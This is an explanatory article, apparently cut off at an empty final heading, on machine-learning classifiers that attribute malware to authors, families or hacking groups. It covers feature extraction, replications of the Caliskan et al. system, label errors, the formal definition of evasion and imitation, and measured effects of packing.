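# Evading machine-learning classifiers of malware authorship and family by changing program style

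## How classifiers infer a malware's author or family

Malware is software that harms, robs or spies on the people whose computers run it. Far more of it exists than human analysts can read. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites two industry counts of more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Security companies and researchers therefore use machine-learning classifiers, which learn from files with known labels to predict the label of a new file. Some classifiers predict only whether a file is malicious, while others predict its malware family or the person or group that wrote it.

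The evidence is usually a binary, a compiled program file made of machine instructions and data. Analysts obtain the source code of malware in very few cases, according to the survey *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro, 2021). Predicting an author from a binary relies on the assumption that programmers have habits and that some of these remain detectable after the code is compiled. But a binary also contains many traces of the tools that produced it. An author can switch tools or rearrange the code without changing what the program does, and this may change the predicted label.

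### Four predictions about one file

Suppose a freelance programmer writes a remote-control program and sells it to several buyers, and one of them, a state-backed hacking group, uses its copy to break into a ministry. Malware detection decides whether a program is malicious, so it should label this file "malicious". Family classification groups malware by shared code or descent, so it should label every buyer's copy with the name of the product. Authorship attribution predicts which person or group wrote a program, so it should name the freelancer. Group attribution is the variant in which the candidates are organised hacking groups, which the industry calls advanced persistent threats or APT groups. It would name the group that broke into the ministry, even though nobody in that group wrote the code.

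Real datasets hold such labels side by side. *EMBER2024* (2025) covers more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files in six formats, with seven types of labels and tags. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), many of the files carry a family label, a threat-group label and a label for the packer. (Packing means storing a program in compressed or encrypted form, to be restored when it runs.)

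The labels are partly guesswork, so every accuracy figure measured against them is uncertain too. Antivirus companies often give one family different names, so Dambra and colleagues used a tool that takes the verdicts of many antivirus products and returns the most likely family. When they gathered the verdicts again 54 days after their collection ended, 9.7% of their 239,417 samples were assigned to a different family. Groups also go by several names, partly because Microsoft names them after weather and the security firm CrowdStrike after animals. *APT-ClaritySet* (Yin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,553 names and aliases for roughly 960 possible groups. Its dataset assigns 34,363 samples to 305 groups and contains 324,538 clusters of identical or nearly identical functions that recur across samples and groups.

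Such sharing weakens the link between a group and a programming style. Gray and colleagues counted ten tools unique to the group Turla and ten that it shares with others; for the group Oil Rig, the counts were nine and eleven. A group label records whom analysts hold responsible for an attack, which is weaker evidence of who wrote the code than a signed contest entry. This is one reason why research on authorship relies so heavily on contests.

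### One program, from source code to features

*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2018) shows the opening lines of a C++ program from a programming contest. The programmer first defines two macros, which are personal abbreviations, using `For` for a loop that counts up and `FOR` for a loop that counts down. Two helper functions, `nextInt` and `nextDouble`, fetch the next number from the input. The program then has two arrays with room for 1,001 numbers each and a main function that reads its input from the file `D-small-attempt0.in`. Another contestant would have solved the same problem with other names, no macros and perhaps no helpers.

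Compilation destroys the most visible of these habits. The compiler replaces each `For` with an ordinary loop before translating the code, so the binary keeps no trace of the abbreviation. Comments, indentation and the names of variables inside functions also disappear. The names of the functions and the two arrays normally stay in the symbol table, a list inside the file that links names to addresses, unless someone strips it out. The name of the input file stays unchanged in the program's data. The choice of 1,001 affects how much memory the program reserves. The helper that fetches numbers appears as a small separate function with calls to it.

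That last habit may or may not survive, depending on the compiler settings. Compiler optimisation, which automatically rewrites a program during compilation to make it faster or smaller, may copy the helper's body into each place that calls it and then remove the helper. *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example in which a function with a three-pass loop and a condition inside it shrinks to three lines of arithmetic. Two programmers who wrote that loop differently could end up with the same three lines.

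The tools also add material to the binary. A Linux binary opens with a header, and tables elsewhere in the file give the positions of sections such as machine code, fixed text and symbol names. These positions are stored as numbers, so when one section grows, numbers change in unrelated parts of the file. Ali and colleagues also point out that two common compilers, GCC and Clang, write the name of the source file into the binary. If a researcher has saved each contestant's program under the contestant's name, the binary contains the correct answer.

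A disassembler next translates the machine code back into readable instructions, sometimes wrongly. A simple disassembler decodes every byte of the file in order, including bytes that aren't code. In an example from Ali and colleagues, the disassembler turned the bytes of one long constant into a series of instructions, including a jump and a logical operation, that the program never executes. The same happens to text. The byte that stores the capital D of `D-small-attempt0.in` is also the code for an instruction that adds one to a register, so the classifier can end up treating a file name as programming style.

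A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something like source code. It has to invent variable names because the originals are lost, and Caliskan and colleagues found that 70 lines of source code came back as 900 lines on average. To measure how much of the original style was left, they compared 150 stylistic features of the source code of 900 programs with the same features of the decompiled code. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have identical proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.35. They then trained a model to predict the source features from the decompiled ones, and its predictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the originals.

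They concluded that compilation changes style but does not erase it. The gap between 0.35 and 0.81 supports that, but contest programs in one language resemble each other, so even a model that always guessed the average program would score well above zero. The paper does not report a score for such a model.

### What a classifier measures

A feature is a measured property of a program that a classifier takes as input. Static features come from the program's file, while dynamic features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does. Dambra and colleagues built a system that used both kinds to sort Windows malware into 670 families.

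| Feature class | What it records | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and sections | Layout and settings of the file | 619 |
| Imports | Outside libraries and functions that the program calls on | 3,863 |
| Strings | Runs of at least four text characters | 10,402 |
| Raw bytes | Runs of four to six consecutive bytes | 13,000 |
| Instructions | Runs of consecutive operation codes | 2,500 |
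| File activity (dynamic) | Operations on files during the run | 60,555 |
| Process activity (dynamic) | Operations on running programs | 28,198 |
| Network activity (dynamic) | Connections during the run | 438 |

Authorship systems often use control flow as well. A disassembler can divide each function into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run from start to finish, and draw an arrow from each block to any block that can run next. The resulting graph shows how the programmer nested loops and conditions, regardless of the individual instructions.

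These feature classes reflect the programmer and the tools to different degrees. Headers mostly reflect the tools. For example, the newest *EMBER* features include the "Rich header", undocumented data added by Microsoft's linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file). Imports depend mainly on what the program has to do, though more than one library function can often do the job. Strings can be very personal, and their author can easily edit them. Raw bytes contain all of this, and a classifier trained on them does not show which part it relies on.

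Dynamic features record what a program does in a sandbox, so changes of style that preserve its behaviour should not affect them. But malware does not always show its behaviour when run. Dambra and colleagues had to discard samples that showed none, and they found that missing behaviour badly hurt the accuracy of the remaining dynamic features. Static features did better than dynamic ones in their tests, and combining the two brought only a marginal gain. Dynamic features also make authorship harder to infer, because two people can write programs that do the same thing.

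### The system of Caliskan and colleagues

Later tests usually target the system that Caliskan and colleagues built to identify the author of a binary. The system uses only static features. One disassembler, ndisasm, decodes every byte of the file as if it were code. A second, radare2, parses the file format, so it can extract symbols and strings and draw control-flow graphs. A commercial decompiler, Hex-Rays, then produces C-like code, which a parser turns into an abstract syntax tree showing how expressions and statements nest. The system counts single items and short sequences in all of these outputs.

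For 900 binaries by 100 programmers this gave about 705,000 features. With all of them in play, the classifier named the right author only slightly more than 30% of the time, because most features were zero for most files. So the researchers cut the list down in two steps. The first kept features with high information gain, which is the amount by which knowing feature $X$ reduces the uncertainty about author $Y$:

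$$IG(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With 100 equally likely authors, $H(Y)$ is about 6.6 bits. Fewer than 2,000 features passed this step, and accuracy rose to 90%. The second step removed redundant features and left 53. These carry about two-thirds of a bit each on average. No single one comes close to identifying an author, so the classifier has to combine them.

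The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training files and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. For a new file, each tree votes for one programmer, and the forest predicts the programmer with the most votes. That programmer's share of the votes serves as a measure of confidence.

The programs came from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which thousands of people solve the same problems under time limits. Each of the 100 programmers had solved nine problems, and the researchers trained the forest on eight and tested it on the ninth, rotating until each problem had served as the test. The forest could not succeed by recognising the task, since everyone in the test had solved the same problem and the training files contained no solution to it. Accuracy was 95%. The researchers had chosen the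 53 features with the help of these 900 files, however, and might have fitted them to those particular programmers. They then applied the same features to 100 other programmers and got 96%, the figure that later work usually quotes.

Blind guessing among 100 candidates would be right 1% of the time. An earlier system by Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller reached 61% for 100 authors. The new system was 83% accurate with 600 candidates, and 65% accurate with 100 candidates when it had only one training program for each. Ali and colleagues later reran the published code on their own selection of contest entries and reached only about 63% for 100 authors.

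Several conditions made the task easier than real casework. The programmers had each worked alone and were not trying to hide, and the symbol tables were intact. The researchers also compiled all files with the same compiler and settings because otherwise, they wrote, "we might end up detecting the compiler instead of the author". They assumed that an analyst could first work out which compiler and settings had produced an unknown file and then prepare the training files to match.

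Their tests outside the contest were smaller. Accuracy was 65% on code by 50 programmers from GitHub, a code-sharing site where people reuse each other's work. The test closest to malware used thirteen Windows programs by four members of a leaked hacker forum. The system correctly attributed the programs of the three members who had enough samples and was least confident about the fourth member's only program, but three people are too few to establish anything about malware authors in general. Caliskan and colleagues thought style "unlikely to provide a 'smoking gun'" for malware. According to *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026), nearly all deep-learning results on source-code authorship still come from the Google Code Jam collection.

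The sources of the 53 features became important later. Ten came from the decompiled code, eight from radare2 and 35 from ndisasm, which cannot tell code from data.

### Who wants to defeat these systems

Malware authors have reason to evade these classifiers, since being named can lead to an indictment, or at least to defences built around their habits. Groups that work for states may also try to make their malware look like someone else's.

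Many other programmers have good reasons to stay anonymous. Caliskan and colleagues describe a developer who fears punishment for releasing a tool to get around censorship, and a surveillance agency that trains a classifier on the public code of likely suspects. Ali and colleagues add people who write software to organise protests. They also warn that a wrong attribution could implicate someone who had nothing to do with the program. Because the same classifier is used in all these cases, a method that protects dissidents would also protect malware authors, and a more reliable classifier would expose both.

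Malware authors can also change a program's predicted label unintentionally. They commonly pack or encrypt their files to get past antivirus software and slow down analysts. This alters most static features, so it can also mislead a family or authorship classifier.

### Evasion and imitation, stated formally

Let $z$ be a program with true label $y$. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns the program into a list of numbers, $\varphi(z) = x$. A classifier $f$ computes a score $h_i(x)$ for every candidate label $i$ and returns the label with the highest score:

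$$f(x) = \arg\max_i h_i(x)$$

Now someone changes $z$ into another program, $z'$, that behaves like $z$. Untargeted evasion, which causes any wrong label, succeeds if

$$f(\varphi(z')) \neq y$$

Imitation, also called targeted evasion, causes one chosen wrong label $t \neq y$, and succeeds if

$$f(\varphi(z')) = t$$

With 100 candidate authors, 99 outcomes count as untargeted evasion and only one counts as imitation, so imitation is normally much harder. Style obfuscation is the general term for changing the properties of a program that indicate its author or family while keeping its behaviour. Gray and colleagues list one further aim, the confidence-loss attack, which removes so much of the author's style that the classifier predicts no author. This attack makes sense only against a classifier that can return no answer.

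"Behaves like" is the difficult part of the definition, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define equivalence through a set of tests. They count $z$ and $z'$ as equivalent if both give the same result on every test. This makes the claim checkable, but only as strong as the tests. Confirming only that the altered file still starts is much weaker evidence of equivalence than comparing outputs over many inputs.

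### Why programs are harder to alter than images

Much of the research on fooling classifiers began with images, which are easy to attack. An attacker can slightly change any pixel's value and still have a valid image that looks the same to a person. The attacker can also use calculus to find which changes move the classifier's score in the desired direction.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the actual objects. For programs, the mapping $\varphi$ from objects to numbers usually has no inverse. Many programs can share one list of numbers, and many lists belong to no working program, so an attacker may know exactly which numbers would fool the classifier and still have no program that produces them. The mapping is also not differentiable, so the attacker cannot follow a gradient from a better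 score back to a better program.

Changes also drag other changes along. Suppose the attacker wants the features to move by an amount $\delta$, for example by making one more library function appear among the imports. The new call needs valid arguments, and it may need further code to prepare them. What the classifier receives is

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features: everything that moved because the program had to stay valid. The attacker generally cannot compute $\eta$ in advance, and it may help the attack or undo it. The same addition can have different side effects in two different programs.

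Pierazzi and colleagues set out four things that any attack on real objects has to specify:

- which changes the attacker is able to make;
- which behaviour has to stay the same, and which tests check it;
- how plausible the result must look to a human who inspects it;
- which routine clean-up steps, such as the removal of code that never runs, the attack has to survive.

In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replaced the last item with "absent artifacts", meaning that the change should leave no telltale traces.

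Two theorems connect the spaces. The first shows that a feature-space attack is necessary for an attack on the real program, because the difference between the features of any successful $z'$ and those of the original is itself a successful change in feature space. The second shows that a feature-space attack is sufficient if the attacker also has valid program changes that can set each feature to any allowed value. Attackers of software rarely have such complete control. An experiment that alters only the feature values, and never builds a program, therefore shows that a classifier might be vulnerable but not whether anyone could exploit it.

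An attacker can make larger changes to a program's features than to an image. People will notice if an altered image differs too much from the original, but a program's features can change by any amount as long as it still works and does not look odd to an analyst. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat the size of the change as less relevant for software than for images.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

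Attack results mean little without a statement of what the attacker knew. A taxonomy by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Pierazzi and colleagues divide knowledge into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker knows some, typically the feature set, and builds a substitute classifier from similar data to practise on. A black-box attacker knows none and can at most submit files and see the classifier's output, though even such an attacker often has a rough idea of what kind of features the classifier uses. White-box experiments are useful for estimating the worst case, but they are weaker evidence of what a malware author who has never seen the classifier could do.

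The success rate of an attack is the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong label. It makes sense to count only files that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand, since a file that already had the wrong label needs no attack. Leaving out files that broke during alteration makes the attack look more successful than it was. Robust accuracy is the share of all samples that the classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack. If a classifier is right on 90% of files and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, provided that the attack does not accidentally correct any of the earlier mistakes. This figure applies only to that attack, and a stronger one may lower it.

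Both measures usually come with the closed-set assumption that the true author, group or family of every test file is among the labels the classifier learned. All eighteen attribution systems that Gray and colleagues reviewed made this assumption, but it often fails in practice. A public dataset available to many group-attribution studies covers 12 groups, whereas Yin and colleagues counted 305. A file from an author, group or family absent from the training data is called an out-of-scope sample. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, point out that a closed-set classifier must still assign such a file to a known group. They propose abstention, in which the classifier gives no label when the evidence is weak.

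Caliskan and colleagues trained a random forest on 100 programmers, then gave it 900 programs by 100 other people. It wrongly attributed every program to one of the programmers it knew. On average, 40% of the trees agreed on the name, compared with 49% when the forest misattributed programs by programmers it did know. Low agreement was therefore a warning sign in both cases, but a system that reports only the winning name would not show it.

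## Replications and audits of authorship classifiers

Caliskan and colleagues reported that their system identified the right contestant 96% of the time, but this figure doesn't show which properties of the files the system relied on. If it relied mainly on how people structure code, an author could evade it only by restructuring code. If it relied on names and file positions, much smaller changes might be enough, and an ordinary change of tools could cause errors even without an attacker. Researchers have investigated this by repeating the experiment on new data and by tracing influential features back to the bytes that produced them.

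### The contest experiment repeated

Ali and colleagues could not use the original files, which Caliskan and colleagues had kept private to protect the programmers, so they rebuilt the dataset from a public archive of Google Code Jam entries from 2008 to 2020. The archive included 801 people who had solved the same nine problems in C++, and the programs of 647 of them compiled without errors. Ali and colleagues drew random sets of authors from this pool: five sets of 20, five of 50 and four of 100.

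The replicators followed the original procedure closely, using the published code, the same compiler with optimisation switched off, and the same analysis tools, in the same versions where possible. They also kept the nine rounds of testing, each with a different problem held back.

| Number of authors | Accuracy in the original study | Accuracy in the replication (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
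| 20 | 99% | 81.6% ± 7.6 |
| 50 | Not reported | 73.2% ± 4.6 |
| 100 | 96% | 62.9% ± 1.6 |

Results for 20 authors depended heavily on which authors were in the set. They ranged from 70% to 89% across the five sets, and single rounds of testing went as low as 50%. An average is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the classifier's answer for one file, and Ali and colleagues ask researchers to report the spread as well.

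The data may explain some of the gap of 33 percentage points between the two studies, because Caliskan and colleagues may have picked authors or problems that were easier to tell apart. An unlucky draw cannot explain the gap, since the four sets of 100 authors, all drawn from one pool, gave almost the same result. The later contest years do not seem to be the cause either, because accuracy on a small sample was even lower when Ali and colleagues used only entries from 2008 to 2014, the period of the original study.

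The procedures also differed in one step of feature selection. Caliskan and colleagues had cut down their feature list in two steps, but their published code contained only the step based on information gain. Ali and colleagues got poor results with 53 features, the original number, so they kept 200. The missing step may also account for part of the gap. Mistakes in the replication are a less likely cause, since two other researchers checked the procedure against the original code and Aylin Caliskan commented on a draft.

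An accuracy of 63% is far above the 1% expected from random guessing, so compiled contest programs clearly contain information about who wrote them. But it is hardly better than the 61% of the older system by Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller, and the classifier still names the wrong person more than a third of the time.

### Data decoded as instructions

To find out what the forest relied on, Ali and colleagues took one model from their best 20-author set and one from their worst. They listed the ten most influential features for each of five authors per model, measuring influence with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Removing repeats left 64 features, of which 33 came from ndisasm, the disassembler that decodes every byte of a file as if it were code. They traced these 33 back to their places in the file and found that 29 came from headers, text, symbol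 tables and other data.

The prominence of `arpl`, `insb` and `outsd` had made the team suspicious, because application programs rarely use these instructions. On 32-bit Intel processors, their codes are the same bytes as the lower-case letters c, l and o. The disassembler had been misreading names in the symbol table as machine instructions.

Numbers undergo the same thing. In the team's example, a short program stores the hexadecimal number 1234567890ABCDEF and prints part of it. The processor keeps the bytes of a number in reverse order, so the file contains EF CD AB 90 78 56 34 12. The disassembler joins the first of these to a zero byte that happens to stand before it, and produces five instructions:

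| Bytes in the file | False instruction | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 00 EF | `add bh,ch` | Add one register to another |
| CD AB | `int 0xab` | Trigger an interrupt |
| 90 | `nop` | Nothing |
| 78 56 | `js` | Jump if the last result was negative |
| 34 12 | `xor al,0x12` | Combine a register with a number, bit by bit |

If the programmer had chosen another number, the classifier would have received other "instructions", although the code would have been the same.

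The 29 features had several origins, and some had more than one. Six contained the name of the source file, which included the contestant's username. Six came from non-text bytes, such as those giving the positions of sections in the file. Four came from function names, two from recurring strings such as `0.out`, and thirteen from various other symbols. These features are weak evidence of authorship to differing degrees. A leaked username would be missing in a real investigation, but a habit of naming output files in a certain way is part of the programmer's style, even if anyone could change the names in seconds.

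This analysis covers only ten authors and two models. A second experiment on all five 20-author sets gives better evidence. The team restricted ndisasm to each file's code section, did not change the other tools, and retrained the forest. Accuracy fell from 82% to 68%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from names and strings, because radare2 and the decompiler continued to supply them.

Restricting the analysis to code also showed that compiler optimisation lowers accuracy, which the misread data had masked. When ndisasm decoded everything, accuracy was between 79% and 82% at every optimisation level. With code alone, accuracy was 68% for unoptimised files and 54% to 57% for optimised ones. Optimisation rewrites the instructions but leaves most names and text unchanged, so a classifier that depends on names and text will appear robust to it.

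Stripping the symbol table does the reverse, since it removes the names and leaves the instructions unchanged. This lowered accuracy from 82% to 58%. Caliskan and colleagues had found the same 24-point loss with 100 authors, from 96% to 72%, and had concluded that stripping was not enough to make a programmer anonymous. That conclusion still holds for contest programs, since 58% among 20 authors is well above chance. But because the instructions did not change, the loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system mostly measures coding style.

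Other systems may have the same problem. Abuhamad and colleagues (2021) reported very high accuracy for a deep-learning system, even on contest programs that had been optimised, stripped and obfuscated. Ali and colleagues suspect that the system identified authors from error messages and similar text, which these changes usually leave intact. They could not check this because neither the system's code nor its data is available.

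### Unused code in contest entries

Classifiers of source code can also learn patterns specific to programming contests. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) tested two such classifiers on 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants who had solved the same eight problems. Because contestants have limited time, most paste a personal template of ready-made code into every entry, whether or not the problem calls for it. A classifier can identify them by this template without learning how they write a solution.

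The team built a tool that deletes unused code. When they applied it only to the test files, the accuracy of both classifiers fell by 48%. When they also applied it to the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original levels. The classifiers had relied on the templates because these were the easiest features to use, but they could use other features when trained without the templates.

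This result is more encouraging than the 14-point drop that Ali and colleagues found after their own retraining. The two are not directly comparable, because source code holds more clues to its author than a binary does. Templates may well have helped the binary classifiers too, since a compiler usually keeps unused functions when optimisation is off.

Flaws of this kind are common in the wider field. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences, two of them on code authorship, and looked for ten typical mistakes. Every paper had at least three. The data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real task in 90% of the papers.

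### Eighteen systems with little in common

One replication of one system is too little evidence to judge how well authorship classifiers work in general, and few other replications exist. Gray and colleagues surveyed eighteen systems for attributing binaries and counted 72 features in use. For 42 of these, only one research group had ever used the feature, so no second team had tested whether it works on other data.

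The survey team could not run any of the systems to completion. Ali and colleagues later got the code of Caliskan and colleagues to work, but had to write additional scripts to adapt it to a new environment. All eighteen evaluations were closed-set, so their accuracy figures exclude the false accusations that files by unknown authors would cause.

Most of this research also assumes that each program has one author, which is true of contest entries but not of much professional software. Xiaozhu Meng tried to attribute individual basic blocks in programs written by several people. With 282 candidate authors, accuracy was 52%. This is far above chance, but an investigator who relied on it would still misattribute almost half the blocks.

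Reliably labeled malware was also scarce. Gray and colleagues found flaws in both public datasets that assigned malware to hacking groups. They published a larger one, *APTClass*, with information about 15,660 samples, but it treats every alias as a separate group. If two security companies use different names for the same hackers, a classifier that learned one name is marked wrong whenever the test label uses the other.

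### Repairs to the group labels

Yin and colleagues set out to fix such problems in *APT-ClaritySet*. They began with 61,083 labelled records from threat reports and other sources. After they had removed damaged files and exact copies, 40,715 remained. Some files had conflicting group labels. For these they calculated

$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a file's labels that name group $i$. They kept the majority label if $G$ was at most 0.2 and otherwise set the label to "unknown". If nine labels out of ten agree, $G$ is 0.18 and the majority wins. With eight out of ten it is at least 0.32, so the file loses its label.

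The team merged aliases by comparing the spelling of group names and the overlap between lists of known aliases, and passed doubtful cases to analysts. This put more than a third of the samples in the final collection under a unified name. However, the method reconciled only 45 of the 401 records with inconsistent names.

Near-duplicate files are a less obvious source of inflated accuracy. A hacking group may reissue the same program many times, changing only a server address. If one copy lands in the training data and another in the test data, the classifier only has to recognise a file almost identical to one it has already seen. Suppose half of the test files have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the classifier identifies all of those correctly but only 40% of the rest. Its measured accuracy will be 70%, but its accuracy on new programs would be 40%.

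Yin and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by comparing the control flow and instruction types of 22,035 executables, and removed 10,477 of them, or 48%. (The published total falls by only 8,440 samples, from 34,363 to 25,923, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) They acknowledge that compiler settings and packing can affect the comparison. Two builds of the same program can therefore both stay in the dataset. The method does not apply to documents and scripts, which make up almost a third of the collection.

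The team also had experts check 1,906 of the labels, and 96.4% were correct, meaning that the original source did attribute that exact file to that group. The experts did not test whether the source was right, or whether the group had written the program or bought it. Better evidence is hard to get even for malware families, which depend only on what the code resembles. According to *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021), there is no known dataset whose creators manually analyzed every sample. Some researchers instead take their labels from published threat reports, which limits them to the files that security companies chose to write about.

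New datasets also take time to replace old ones. In 2026, Williams and colleagues still trained their classifier on *APTMalware*, a collection from 2019 or earlier that covers 12 groups. Its smallest group has 32 samples and its largest has 961, which is 27% of the total. A classifier that labeled every file as the largest group would be right 27% of the time, so random guessing among the 12 groups is too low a baseline.

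### How wrong labels distort accuracy

Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels in a test set is wrong. Measured accuracy counts agreement with the labels, while true accuracy counts agreement with the facts. The two can differ only on files with a wrong label, so

$$|A_{\text{measured}} - A_{\text{true}}| \le e$$

Wrong labels in the test set can make a classifier's measured accuracy too low or too high. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be 90% accurate. A classifier that has learned the same mistakes from its training data may appear to be perfect while being right about only 90% of the files.

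Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, measured how large $e$ can get for families of Android malware. They collected 8,172 samples whose families human analysts had named in published reports, and compared these names with the output of two tools that combine the verdicts of many antivirus products. Where the tools named a family, one contradicted the analysts on 43% of the samples and the other on 37%. On 25% of the samples that both tools labelled, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the analysts. If 43% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a classifier with a measured accuracy of 90% must have reproduced most of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy is between 47% and 67%.

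The team then trained two existing classifiers on different sets of labels and tested them against the analysts' labels. Both classifiers were about 97% accurate when trained on the analysts' labels, but only 44% to 60% accurate when trained on labels from the two tools or from a single antivirus product.

Accuracy depended on the pattern of the labeling errors as well as their number. Bai and colleagues replaced correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, at the same rate at which the single antivirus product had disagreed with the analysts. Accuracy was still 81%, compared with 45% using the product's real labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if a product consistently gives one family the name of another, the classifier learns that as a rule. Some of the errors were only in the names, since the classifiers still grouped most members of a family together. The analysts can be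 wrong too, and the team discarded four samples because the reports contradicted each other.

These percentages apply to families of phone malware and may be quite different for hacking groups, but group labels can have the same kind of consistent error. If one company wrongly attributes a shared tool to a group and others repeat the claim, every copy of the tool may receive the same wrong label, and a classifier will learn it. The expert check of *APT-ClaritySet* would not catch this error, because the label would match its source. The value of $e$ for actual authorship is unknown.

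## Measurements of packed malware

Researchers have measured the effect of packing on malware detection in some detail, and its effect on family classification less thoroughly. There is hardly any evidence about its effect on authorship attribution.

### What packing hides and what it leaves visible

*Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes how packers usually work. The packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a stub, a short piece of code that restores the original in memory when someone runs the file. Static analysis therefore finds the stub's instructions and a large block of data that looks random. It cannot read the original instructions or most of the original strings, and the import table often lists little more than the functions that the stub uses.

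Analysts can measure how random the data looks by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of bytes that have the value $b$. Entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits when all 256 values are equally common, and well-compressed or encrypted data comes close to this maximum. Packing hides a program by compressing or encrypting it, which often raises the file's entropy enough to show that it is packed.

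Parts of the original file can also survive packing. Windows cannot load a program without a valid header and section table, and many packers keep some of the original imports or resources such as version information.

Legitimate developers also pack their software, to make downloads smaller, protect their code from copying or prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a security company had received from customers between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the benign files were packed. The paper also cites a study of three million downloads from 2014, in which 58% of malicious and 54% of benign files used known packers.

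Counts of packed malware tend to be too low because many tools recognise packers by known signatures, while malware authors often write their own packers. *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) cites an older survey that found custom packers in 35% of malicious files. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (Zhong, Qian et al., 2026) tested open-source tools on about 30,000 Windows programs, using successful unpacking as proof that a file was packed. On average, the tools recognised 63.6% of packed files, and those that also name the packer named it correctly for 44.8%.

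Packing can mislead a classifier by hiding code that the classifier could have used. It can also become a false signal if it coincides with the label in the training data. If all the malware in a training set is packed and none of the benign software is, the rule "packed means malicious" is 100% accurate on that set. On a set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, where 75% of the malicious files and 50% of the benign files are packed, the same rule would be right only 62.5% of the time. In family classification, a classifier might learn to recognise the stub of the packer that a family usually uses, which works until the family changes packers or another family adopts the same one.

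In an early experiment on detection, *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) applied one common packer to a test set of about 80,000 files. Three of four commercial antivirus products then missed much more malware, and one product's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 60.8%. The researchers thought packing had hidden the byte patterns these products rely on. Two machine-learning models still detected over 92% of the packed malware, but their accuracy on benign files fell from 92.1% to 74.8% for one and from 90.7% to 68.1% for the other. Most of the packed files in the models' training data had been malicious.

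### Controlled tests of malware detection

Aghakhani and colleagues studied the false signal by varying the training data. Their collection from 2017 contained 4,396 unpacked benign programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They looked for packing partly by running the files, which can reveal packers that have no known signature. They then put the programs through nine existing packers and one of their own, producing 341,444 files whose packer they knew. When they compared these files with the originals, 94.56% behaved the same way.

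They first trained a random forest on unpacked benign and packed malicious programs. On new files of the same two kinds, it raised false alarms on 2.6% of the benign files and missed 3.8% of the malicious ones, but on packed benign files it raised false alarms 23.4% of the time. The first test could not have revealed this problem because its files had the same bias as the training set, with no packed benign programs.

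In another experiment, the team trained the forest on benign files from one group of packers and malicious files from another, then swapped the groups for the test. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the packers. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the forest had learned to recognise the packers and was using them to label files as benign or malicious.

Training on packed benign files reduced the problem by weakening the link between packing and malice. With no such files in training, the forest raised false alarms on 99.8% of the benign programs that the team had packed. When all the benign training files were packed, the figure was 16.0%. However, in a parallel experiment on the original collection, false alarms on unpacked files rose from 3.2% to 16.2% as packed benign files replaced unpacked ones in training.

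The forest could also tell benign from malicious files when both had gone through the same packer. For each of the nine existing packers, its false-alarm and miss rates were both below 10%. This contradicts the common belief that a static classifier can learn nothing from packed files. But the features that survived packing often had little to do with what a program does. For example, traces of an embedded archive format appeared in 6,717 benign programs and only 1,269 malicious ones, and most packers left them in place. A classifier can use such traces to separate the two classes in this collection, but they may not work in another.

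The classifiers transferred poorly to packers that were not in their training data. When the team left one packer out of the training data and tested on it, false alarms exceeded 40% for three of the nine packers. A random forest trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original collection, where many files had probably been packed with packers outside those nine.

The team found similar trouble in commercial products in February 2019, when it submitted packed programs to six antivirus engines that, according to their makers, relied on machine learning and static features. Depending on the engine and the packer, these flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs as malicious. They flagged packed malware at almost the same rates, so their verdicts barely distinguished malicious packed files from benign ones. Those products have changed since, but researchers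 often take training labels from antivirus verdicts, and a dataset from that period may list packed benign programs as malware.

### An audit of what detectors learn

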